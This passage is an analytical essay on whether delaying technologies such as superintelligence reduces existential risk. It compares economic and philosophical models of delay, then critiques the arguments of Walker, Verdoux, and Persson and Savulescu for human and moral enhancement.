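These defences can lose funding even after they have worked. In August 2025 the American health department said it was ending 22 projects to develop messenger RNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, less than five years after the first of these vaccines reached the public. Its leaders questioned how well the vaccines worked against respiratory infections, while many vaccine scientists said the decision would slow the country's response to the next pandemic.

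## Does slowing technology reduce risk or only postpone it?

Delaying a dangerous technology gives people time to prepare for it, but also leaves them exposed for longer to the dangers they already face. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this trade-off. Some models imply that humanity should wait for decades and others that it should speed up, mainly because they use different assumptions about what happens to the danger in the meantime.

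### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, every year that thousands of nuclear warheads are ready to launch brings another chance of war. A step risk, which Ord calls a "transition risk", arises once, during a transition. If someone switches on the first superintelligent machine and it proves safe, that danger is over.

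People reduce a state risk by leaving the dangerous situation quickly. Hurrying doesn't reduce a step risk, and it increases the risk if people are less prepared when they take the step. Many technologies involve both kinds. The first laboratory to make a new virus takes a step risk that the virus will escape, and once the method is public, there is a state risk that somebody will use it.

### When is it worth waiting?

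Suppose that humanity faces a background risk of s a year, and that a coming transition would cause a catastrophe with probability k. Preparation lowers k at a rate of r a year. If a successful transition also ends the background risk, the chance of surviving a wait of t years and then the transition is

P(survival) = e^(−st) × (1 − k(t)).

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at a rate of s and increases the second at a rate of rk/(1 − k). Delay therefore pays while

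rk / (1 − k) > s.

The gain from another year of delay shrinks as k falls, and the best time to go ahead is when k has fallen to s/(r + s).

The figures below are only illustrative. In every row, the transition would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it happened today.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in transition risk | Best delay | Total risk with the best delay | Total risk after waiting 100 years |
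|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 78 years | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 15 years | 2% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 33 years | 5% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 years | Just under 10% | 13% |
| 0.1% | None | None | 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 5% | None | 10% | 63% |

If preparation doesn't lower the transition risk, delay only postpones it and adds background risk. If preparation lowers the transition risk by just 1% a year, the best delay reduces the total risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point. Even when a delay is worthwhile, people can wait too long. In the third row, a 33-year delay halves the risk, but a 100-year delay loses nearly all of that benefit.

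Binder (2021) sets out the general rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and applies it to superintelligence. Developers should wait as long as another year's delay would reduce the launch risk by more than the background risk for that year. If the launch risk fell by 10% a year and the background risk were 0.1% a year, they should wait until the launch risk had fallen to about 1%. Binder adds that if the background risk never falls below some minimum above zero, they should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because waiting forever would make extinction certain.

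A government that put its own chance of being destroyed by an enemy at 1% a year would not wait that long. It would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger, because a selfish government might then want to launch while the risk was still too high for humanity. This is possible, but the government in this example would launch soon anyway. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, whereas without the technique it would launch in about three years, at a risk of 9%. Publishing the technique would do harm only if somebody could have used those three years to stop the launch or to build a safer system first.

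### Fifty years of safety research

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, eliminating the risk would take about fifty years.

McAleese compares this with Ord's estimates of state risks. Ord gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century. Natural hazards and natural pandemics add very little to the total, which is about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it would increase state risk. McAleese says humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

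But superintelligence might also protect people from other new technologies. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics, other known technologies and unforeseen ones add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, people might avoid most of that 8%. McAleese therefore thinks speeding up AI could reduce the total risk if these other dangers are larger than the risk from AI, or growing.

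That comparison is misleading because the benefit of a delay depends on how much each risk changes per year. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% comes to less than 0.1% a year, so a year of safety research would remove more than ten times as much risk as the delay added. On these figures, delay would stop being worthwhile only if research lowered the AI risk by less than about 0.05 percentage points a year. The case for hurrying would be stronger if the other dangers were all expected in the next few years.

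The conclusion depends on McAleese's guess about the pace of research, which he admits is very uncertain. He also describes how delay could increase the AI risk. Computers would keep getting cheaper while the leading developers waited, so many more groups might be able to build a superintelligence when the delay ended, including some with no safety staff. Delaying hardware progress too would reduce this problem, but chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

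### Do richer societies buy more safety?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who care about humanity's survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their argument concerns technology in general, and they accept that favouring vaccines over methods for engineering pathogens may be better still.

They begin with a world that has no safety policy. If δ is the risk of catastrophe per year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is

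P(survival) = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt,

the risk added up over all future time. Suppose that δ depends only on how advanced technology is. Moving faster then means spending less time at each dangerous level. If humanity has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.5% a year, the stage brings a total risk of 18% if it lasts 40 years and 9.5% if it lasts 20.

This helps only if the later stages are safe. If the hazard rate δ never falls towards zero, the cumulative hazard X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain, so the speed of technological development only changes when it happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore need a reason to expect the risk to fall, and the reason they give is rising wealth.

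In their full model, technology at level A allows people to consume A, but they can give some of this up to be safer. If they keep a share x,

C = Ax and δ = cA^α x^β,

where C is consumption and c is a constant. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous better technology is, and β how much the sacrifice helps. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of technology doubles the risk if people keep consuming the same share. If they spend all the extra wealth on safety instead, x falls by half and so does the risk. The authors assume that β is larger than α, because otherwise people could never reduce the risk without becoming poorer.

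Whether people will pay for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. If γ is higher, each doubling is worth less, so rich people value staying alive far more than consuming more. They spend a growing share of their wealth on safety, and risk rises for a time and then falls. In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Many economists estimate that it is, and the simulation uses 1.5.

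The simulation starts with a risk of 0.1% a year, which rises for about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, the same gain as removing all risk for the next ten years. Halving the risk for the next twenty years would raise it slightly more, by about 0.8 points. Nobody knows how to produce such a jump in technology, so even on this model, ordinary safety measures may be a better use of effort.

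There is some evidence that wealth leads to safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major American safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But health care mostly protects the people who buy it, whereas preventing extinction is a public good. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates spending on safety, because it leaves out regulation and measures with other purposes.

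In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised a more serious objection to an early draft. He argued that states build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear does not go away as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly warn that the turn to safety might never come if people fail to coordinate, or if they permanently set the aims of a powerful AI before they understand the danger.

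Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of their own in which speed is fatal. Suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances, so that

δ = A / (1 + t)².

The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 14% if technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, but zero if it grows even slightly faster than 1 + t. In McAleese's model, too, safety depends on how many years people have had to work on it. The strongest argument for acceleration therefore depends on wealth or technology producing safety, while the strongest argument for delay depends on time producing it.

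Both probably contribute, but on different timescales. In the simulation, the risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. A reader of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years, when people worried about AI usually discuss the next 20 to 100. A gradual increase in demand for safety offers little protection against a technology that could arrive within ten years.

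### When discovery itself is dangerous

If the danger comes from making discoveries, slowing down may not reduce it. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of destroying the world carry a total risk of about 9.6%, whether people do them in a year or a century. To reduce the risk, people would have to skip some of the experiments.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other possibilities by making yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles total risk, as might happen if hurried researchers checked their work less carefully. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers total risk. A safety policy strengthens the case for acceleration in their model, partly because one protective measure can cover many experiments. This is true of testing sewage for new diseases, but not of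 protective equipment, which every laboratory needs.

A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate has an upper limit if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

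A simplified example shows how little this settles about the present. Suppose that people have to cross a certain stretch of technology, and let v be their speed, with today's speed equal to 1. Crossing it adds a state risk of a/v and a step risk of bv, so the total is lowest when

v = √(a/b).

If a is 4% and b is 1%, the safest speed is twice the current one, which lowers the total risk from 5% to 4%. If the two values are swapped, the safest speed is half the current one, and the total falls by the same amount. The safest speed is above zero in both cases, but people still have to estimate both risks to know whether to speed up or slow down.

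### How much risk is prosperity worth?

The economist Chad Jones asks instead how much risk people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but, until it is switched off, has a constant chance each year of causing extinction.

This is a simplified version of the calculation, with illustrative figures. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worth the risk as long as people value a 10% rise in consumption more than avoiding a 1% chance of death. The planner should therefore stop when people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. Suppose they now value it at six times.

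If γ is 1, this ratio rises slowly and reaches ten only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a risk of about 4%. A modest disagreement about how much extra money is worth therefore changes the acceptable risk of extinction by a factor of more than seven.

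Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Jones's planner accepts much more risk if the AI also reduces deaths from other causes. The planner is then risking lives to save lives, and the value of lives saved does not fall with wealth as the value of extra consumption does.

In both Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, a high γ means that rich people care more about staying alive than about consuming more. Jones's planner therefore stops early, because Jones assumes that stopping can make people safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that people are already in danger and would remain so if technology stopped, so in their model a high γ is a reason to speed up.

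### Is faster science worth the danger?

Clancy asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science when doing so may bring engineered pandemics sooner. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

He then assumes that biology will eventually advance enough to cause a sudden and lasting increase in the risk of a man-made pandemic, and that faster science makes this happen sooner. If there is no danger to civilisation as a whole, the benefits of faster science still outweigh the harm unless the new dangers would kill more than about 0.15% of the world's population each year, or about 12 million people at today's population. The forecasts Clancy uses from the 2022 tournament are well below this level, even those of the experts.

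Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from these dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, people should not speed up science if they value humanity's future at more than 100 years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the threshold would be roughly 14,000 years, all else equal. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

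He asks a narrower question than whether to slow science down, since the philanthropist can spend the money on something else. He also describes a case in which acceleration would clearly backfire. If AI companies, which work separately, are going to develop the defence against engineered viruses, a grant that speeds up only biology lengthens the dangerous period before that defence arrives.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | Conclusion | What would reverse it |
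|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Research lowers the AI risk by about one point a year | Delay superintelligence | Much slower research, or other dangers arriving very soon |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Richer societies buy enough safety | Speed up technology in general | Rivalry or bad policy that keeps safety spending low |
| Jones | Extra consumption loses value quickly | Use a risky AI only briefly | Consumption that keeps its value, or an AI that saves many lives |
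| Clancy | The superforecasters are right about extinction | Speed up science | The experts being right, if the long-run future is very valuable |

### Does delay waste the future?

Slowing technology might not be worthwhile, even if it made the future safer, if too much were lost during the delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The estimate is more than ten trillion if the supercluster would contain only biological humans, and about 10²⁹ if computers could run human minds.

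Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, each equally valuable, then reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million years. The 33-year delay in the earlier example lowers the risk by five points, so it gains the equivalent of 50 million years in exchange for 33.

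Bostrom's argument implies that people should nearly always choose safety over speed, if they count possible future people as much as present ones and value the distant future as much as the near one. It supports delay only if delay reduces the risk. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that faster growth is safer, the argument supports faster growth.

Some philosophers hold that never coming into existence harms nobody, so extinction is bad only for people who are alive or will be. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that this view favours faster technological development, because advanced medicine can save people only if it arrives before they die. He developed the point at length in 2026.

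### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to an operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If ageing stopped and everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence that has a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

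(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life only to 60 more years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research continues. The earlier delay rule still roughly applies, but for people who care only about their own survival, ordinary mortality of about 2.5% a year replaces the background risk of extinction. If research lowers the launch risk by 5% a year, they should launch once it falls to about a third. People who care only about humanity's survival, and face a background risk of 0.1% a year, should wait until it falls to 2%. If the launch risk starts at 50%, the first group would wait about eight years and the second about 65.

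The 33-year delay shows how far apart these views are. It would reduce the chance of extinction by five percentage points, saving about 400 million of the people now alive in expectation. But at the present rate, about two billion people would die of other causes during the delay. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, the delay would be terrible for people alive today, though excellent for later generations. Otherwise, most of the harm from waiting disappears.

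Even so, Bostrom recommends against launching at once in most of his cases. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study it and use it to help with the research. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan would require developers to stop when they were closest to an enormous reward and most afraid of being overtaken.

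The best launch date also differs between people. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose, so they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A cure for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would let everyone wait longer.

Bostrom says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the analysis of what would minimise existential risk. In the discussion of the paper, he also appears to have told readers that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Some readers felt that society should not make decisions on that basis. One answer was that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view and care little about people in other countries. That describes politics fairly, but it doesn't show that decisions should be made that way.

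### The danger of stopping for too long

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, permanent stagnation makes a catastrophe certain because the yearly risk never falls. They imagine the world returning to the technology of 1924. The risk might be much lower at first, but people would face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If they kept repeating that century, one of the standoffs would eventually end in disaster.

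Growth that continues but slows may not be enough either. With the values used in the simulation, humanity can survive indefinitely only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. This threshold is below exponential growth but still very demanding, and it depends on the exact form of the model.

A participant in the discussion of the early draft objected that stopping growth would reduce the risk, because nobody would invent new dangerous technologies. This is partly right. Existing nuclear weapons would remain, but mirror bacteria might never be made. The simulation's 0.1% annual risk covers every danger that people create, so the risk in a stagnant world could be considerably lower than that.

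Much depends on how low the annual risk is during stagnation. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years would be 63%. At the 0.003% that McAleese takes from Ord, it would be 3%, and only about 26% even over 10,000 years. A 30-year pause would carry a 3% chance of catastrophe at the higher rate and 0.1% at the lower. Permanent stagnation would certainly be fatal in the end, but that is a weak argument against a pause of a few decades.

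A better argument is that a temporary pause might become permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. In the example with a 33-year delay, waiting lowers the total risk from 10% to 5%, so a chance of more than about 5% that the pause never ends would cancel the benefit. Past pauses in research have mostly ended within a few years, but funders and scientific societies ran them and could easily change their minds. A world authority strong enough to stop every country from developing a profitable technology for 33 years might also be strong enough to make the pause permanent.

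## Is developing advanced technology under safeguards the safest choice?

In his 2009 essay *Ship of Fools*, Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, compared the main responses to existential risk and concluded that people would be safest if they used technology to alter themselves. Philippe Verdoux compared the responses in a paper later that year, reached the same conclusion and developed the argument further. This is the most ambitious form of development under safeguards, because it would change the people who control dangerous technology as well as the technology itself.

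### Walker's three options

Walker was answering people who thought it reckless to create posthumans, descendants so altered that they would no longer count as human. He agreed that the attempt might be "a very dangerous social experiment". But in a passage reprinted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he argued that not trying is even more dangerous, because a future with only humans will probably end in extinction.

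Walker compared three policies. Under one, "steady as she goes", people would keep developing technologies that change the world but would not use them to redesign human beings. He expected this to give more and more people the means to do enormous harm, especially through biotechnology.

He thought relinquishment would require governments to destroy the existing tools and knowledge of genetic engineering as well as stop new research. He compared it to Prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because anyone could learn to brew and find the equipment. The policy would also have to be worldwide, and no country would give up genetics without good assurance that the others had too.

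Walker favored creating posthumans who were smarter and more virtuous than people today. He reasoned that fears about technology are ultimately fears of stupidity and viciousness, so the brightest and most virtuous beings would be the best leaders in dangerous times. He saw little extra danger if the experiment went wrong, since posthumans "probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have".

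Prohibition is good evidence that people would break a ban on dangerous technology, but poor evidence that a ban would make no difference. Economists have estimated that Americans' drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, and later recovered to 60 or 70%. A ban on dangerous biology would also face much less demand, since hardly anyone wants a plague. However, violations could do far more harm, because a country can survive thousands of illegal breweries but might not survive a single engineered plague.

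### Verdoux's pessimistic version

Verdoux was a pen name of Émile Torres, who at the time also wrote as Phil Torres and has since become a prominent critic of transhumanism. The paper is an attempt to refine Walker's argument, so its agreement with him is not independent support.

Most transhumanists believed that technology had steadily improved human life. Verdoux denied this, partly citing evidence that health declined after people took up farming, and argued that technology had also made extinction more likely. His position is consistent, since someone can think technological development has been bad and still think that reversing it would be worse. Even James Hughes, who is much more hopeful, conceded in *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010) that humanity might regress or annihilate itself.

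Verdoux also held that technology gets credit for solving problems it created. Kurzweil, for example, had suggested using police nanobots to destroy runaway nanomachines. If the nanobots succeeded, people would be about as safe as they were before anyone invented nanomachines, but they would have an expensive defence to maintain. Similarly, cars were meant to clean up cities by replacing horses and their manure. Summarising the paper in *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres (2009) adds the example of filters that remove industrial pollution from drinking water.

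This is a fair reason not to count every defence as progress, though it doesn't apply to defences against natural threats such as asteroids. More importantly, it supports restraint better than enhancement. If a defence against nanomachines only restores the safety people had without them, the simpler policy is not to build them. To reject that policy, Verdoux would have to show that restraint is impossible or too dangerous.

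Verdoux tried to show that developing advanced technology under safeguards is the safest choice by going through the alternatives. Verdoux agreed with Kurzweil that a broad ban would drive the work underground, and added that amateurs there would be more dangerous than professionals in proper laboratories. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wanted to forbid only the redesign of human beings, because he thought equal rights depend on a shared human nature. Verdoux replied that people would break this ban too, and that Fukuyama had no plan for technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses. Verdoux rejected primitivism because it would cause too much suffering, and concluded that transhumanism was the "safest unsafe passage" into the future, even though it would increase the danger of self-destruction.

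### What a count of risks can show

To show that the danger was growing, Verdoux compared the one or two kinds of existential risk that existed before 1945 with the 23 listed in Bostrom's 2002 paper. Verdoux concluded that technology would have multiplied the number of kinds by 12 to 23 between 1945 and 2045, the year by which Kurzweil expected advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to culminate.

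The two numbers measure different things. Bostrom's list includes natural disease, hostile aliens, and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that gets shut down. These dangers, if real, are much older than 1945. Four of the 23 entries are catch-alls for something unforeseen. Two more concern technological progress stopping permanently, which is a danger of restricting technology rather than developing it.

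Even a consistent count of dangers would be a poor measure of their total probability. Twenty-three dangers, each as unlikely as the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid this century (1 in 120,000), would have a combined probability of roughly 1 in 5,200. Ord's estimate for artificial intelligence alone is more than 500 times that.

Verdoux recognised that number and probability are different, but also cited a series of estimates that seemed to show the danger rising. They included Kennedy's odds for 1962, Leslie's 30% for the next 500 years, Bostrom's estimate of at least 25%, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that civilisation had only an even chance of surviving the century. These figures don't form a trend, because Kennedy was talking about a nuclear war, which many people would probably survive, and Leslie's 30% over five centuries comes to only about 7% per century. Later estimates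 are mostly lower than Rees's, but that doesn't show that the world has become safer.

The paper goes further and suggests a possible "existential risk singularity", a time when new dangers appear so quickly that extinction is almost certain. It argues that the worst dangers come from certain technologies and that these are advancing exponentially, so the dangers must be growing exponentially too. That doesn't follow. Airlines, for example, carry more than ten times as many passengers as in 1970, yet far fewer people die in crashes each year. Torres admitted concentrating on new dangers and neglecting the defences that might grow just as fast.

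### Options missing from the list

An argument by elimination works only if the list of options is complete and every rejected option fails. Walker and Verdoux both compared enhancement with a ban on whole fields and a ban on redesigning people, and Verdoux also considered primitivism. Neither seriously considered fine-grained relinquishment, which Verdoux mentioned only in a note, or the kind of regulation Hughes had proposed two years earlier. Verdoux accepted that differential development might give some protection against foreseeable dangers, but never compared it with the other options. These measures may also work together even if each would fail alone.

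The objections that eliminate the rivals also apply, in part, to enhancement.

| Objection | Option it is meant to eliminate | Does it apply to enhancement? |
|---|---|---|
| People would continue the work in secret | Broad relinquishment, or a ban on redesigning people | Yes, because people who ignore bans would ignore safety rules too |
| Every country would have to take part | Broad relinquishment | Partly, since one country could enhance its own people but would still face attackers from elsewhere |
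| There is no plan for dual-use technology | A ban on redesigning people only | Yes, at least until enhanced people can do something about it |
| The transition would cause terrible suffering | Primitivism | Much less, though failed experiments could harm the children involved |

Secret work is an especially difficult problem for anyone who favours development under safeguards, because a hidden laboratory that can evade a ban on making a pathogen can also evade a safety code. If inspectors can enforce a safety code, they can also enforce some bans. Verdoux wanted technology designed "in a strategically prudent manner", but did not say what the precautions would be or who would enforce them.

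In *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres also treated feasibility unevenly, calling it "entirely implausible" that people would give up a whole field or stop redesigning human beings, but transhumanism merely difficult. The record of restraint is mixed but includes the American renunciation of biological weapons, whereas nobody has yet created a posthuman. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, claimed that the technology to attempt it was much closer than many people realised. Eighteen years later, the only confirmed births from edited embryos are the three from He Jiankui's experiment, and his edits were not meant to raise intelligence. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the most promising embryo from a couple's batch would add only about 2.5 IQ points.

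Enhancement might become much more powerful, but it would still be slow to take effect. A child whose embryo was edited tomorrow would probably be at least 40 before having much influence over a government. If Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe is spread evenly over the century, the chance of one in those 40 years is about 7%. Unenhanced people would have to manage that danger with treaties, vaccines and inspections. Drugs or implants for adults could work sooner, but no existing drug makes people wise.

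A reader who commented on a reply to Walker in The New Atlantis pointed out that Walker had combined two claims. People may well need new technology to deal with the dangers existing technology has created, but it doesn't follow that they should re-engineer the human body. The reader expected increasingly intelligent machines to extend human abilities long before anyone bred a cleverer human, and that prediction has held up well. Someone can therefore want better vaccines and a defence against asteroids and still oppose creating posthumans.

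### How sure would the designers have to be?

Suppose that researchers did propose detailed safeguards and calculated that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that such a figure gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability of a catastrophe X, given an argument A, is

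P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

Suppose the calculated risk is 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is 30%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. Most of that comes from the possibility of error, so an independent check would help more than refining the same calculation.

This correction applies to every response, including a ban whose supporters are too sure it will hold. It matters more for enhancement because there is so little experience to check the reasoning against. Trying an enhancement on a few volunteers would reveal some medical side effects, but not how a society behaves when a small group is much more intelligent than everyone else.

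### Would cleverer people be safer?

Verdoux gave one positive reason for enhancement. Human knowledge has grown so much that each person understands a smaller share of it, and cleverer people might manage complicated dangers better. But the same drugs and implants could help people who want to cause a disaster. If a population of N people contains a proportion v who would cause a catastrophe if they could, and a proportion c of those have the skill, the number of capable attackers is

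N × v × c.

If one in a million of the world's eight billion people were willing to carry out such an attack, and one in a hundred of those were capable of it, there would be 80 attackers. If enhancement raised the capable share to one in ten, there would be 800, and the willing share would have to fall to one in ten million to bring the number back to 80. Enhancement would strengthen the defenders too, but some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop.

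In a 2008 paper and their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that moral improvement matters more than intelligence. In their account, human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. It has also always been easier to do great harm than great good, since one person can kill many people in a minute but can rarely save as many. Modern weapons and climate change make these limits far more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu doubted that education would improve people quickly enough, so they wanted research into drugs or genetic changes that might make people more altruistic and fair. In 2008 they also argued that safe and effective moral enhancements, if they existed, should be compulsory.

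Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. John Harris, a philosopher who supports many other kinds of enhancement, objected that good behaviour has moral worth only if people are free to do wrong. He also thought that better reasoning would often produce better conduct. Persson and Savulescu answered that people who are naturally more altruistic are no less free than others. That is a good answer to Harris's worry about freedom, as long as the treatment changes what people want rather than simply preventing them from acting.

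The practical objections to moral enhancement are more damaging. Oxytocin, a hormone that some researchers hoped would make people kinder, seems in some experiments to make them favour their own group, which is nearly the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu wanted. Elizabeth Fenton pointed out that moral enhancement would depend on the scientific progress they considered dangerous. And unenhanced people would have to decide what counts as moral.

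Moral enhancement would also have to reach almost everyone. Treating only half of the people willing to destroy civilisation would achieve little, for the reason Bostrom gave, and those who most needed treatment would be the least likely to volunteer. To find and treat them all, a government would need powers at least as draconian as those Walker feared from relinquishment. Milder treatments might still make voters and leaders more willing to cooperate on slower dangers such as climate change, which depend more on how the average person behaves.

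### Whose virtue?

Charles Rubin, a political scientist, wrote in The New Atlantis that Walker's argument was close to a tautology, because a project to create wiser and more virtuous beings will produce such beings if it succeeds. Walker had to show that it would probably succeed.

Rubin also doubted that people could recognise success. Human ideas of virtue depend on the kind of beings humans are, and posthumans would be different beings. He compared people judging posthuman kindness to his cat, which cannot understand that he limits its food for its own good. Posthumans' approval of themselves would not settle the matter either, because radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged it, as Blackford notes in *Destiny and Desire*.

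His other main objection was that posthumans might replace human civilisation instead of leading it through danger. He rejected Walker's claim that the capacity for evil had almost reached its limit, because neuroscience might make new kinds of pain possible and some transhumanists wanted to redesign all of nature.

In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) responds to the fear of replacement by arguing that new forms of life do not usually eliminate older ones. Bacteria continued to flourish after more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards survived the spread of mammals. He adds that even if humans did eventually vanish, posthumans might keep human values.

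His biological examples are true but rather distant from the case of posthumans. The closest precedent is the appearance of modern humans, and every other species of *Homo* has since died out, some of them probably because of us. Bacteria survived partly because they live in places and on foods that larger organisms don't need, but posthumans might want the same land, energy and political power as humans.

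Whether it would matter if posthumans replaced humans depends on why survival matters. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a world of flourishing posthumans could count as a success even if no humans remained. But in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the writer Erik Hoel finds it horrifying that life might continue in a form that has nothing in common with ours. Someone who agrees with Hoel cannot accept replacement as a way to prevent extinction.

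### Is there a middle way?

Ćirković's essay reviews two recent books. One of them, Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), compares transhumanists with environmentalists who would welcome human extinction, and defends a humanism that rejects both. Ćirković answers that this middle way is unstable. Evolution and culture will keep changing people whatever they decide, so he thinks it is better to steer the change than to rely on luck to avoid disaster. He asks whether Kirsch's humanists would ban advanced AI research, and what they would do about a fanatic armed with existing weapons.

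Regulators and funders have partial answers to these reasonable questions. The fanatic is just as much a problem for transhumanists, because he could refuse moral enhancement. Ćirković concludes that the only real alternatives are transhumanism and antihumanism, but he defines transhumanism as any view that the human condition is not fixed and can be improved by rational problem-solving. Nearly everyone who supports vaccines or arms control would qualify. His conclusion is therefore much less controversial than it sounds, and it gives no reason to prefer redesigning people to improving laboratory inspections.

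Ćirković is harsher about Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), which attacks Silicon Valley's hopes for the future. Becker writes that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were on its way, people would be safer on Earth than in a Martian base that depended on supplies from home. Ćirković objects that any settlement would depend on Earth only at first, so the sooner people start one, the sooner it could survive alone. Both could be right, since a base might be useless as a refuge for a century and valuable afterwards. Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by saying that space settlement is impossible and that it would waste resources, but both claims can be true because a failed attempt would still use resources.

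### Who gets to choose?

Walker called the creation of posthumans an experiment, and everyone alive would be part of it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the study of existential risk for letting a small group make such judgements for humanity. They call the field's dominant outlook a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism with the views that people should maximise total well-being and that effects on the distant future usually matter most.

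Cremer and Kemp give evidence that few people share these beliefs. Less than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists want to maximise total well-being. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who answered were men. Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would do the same.

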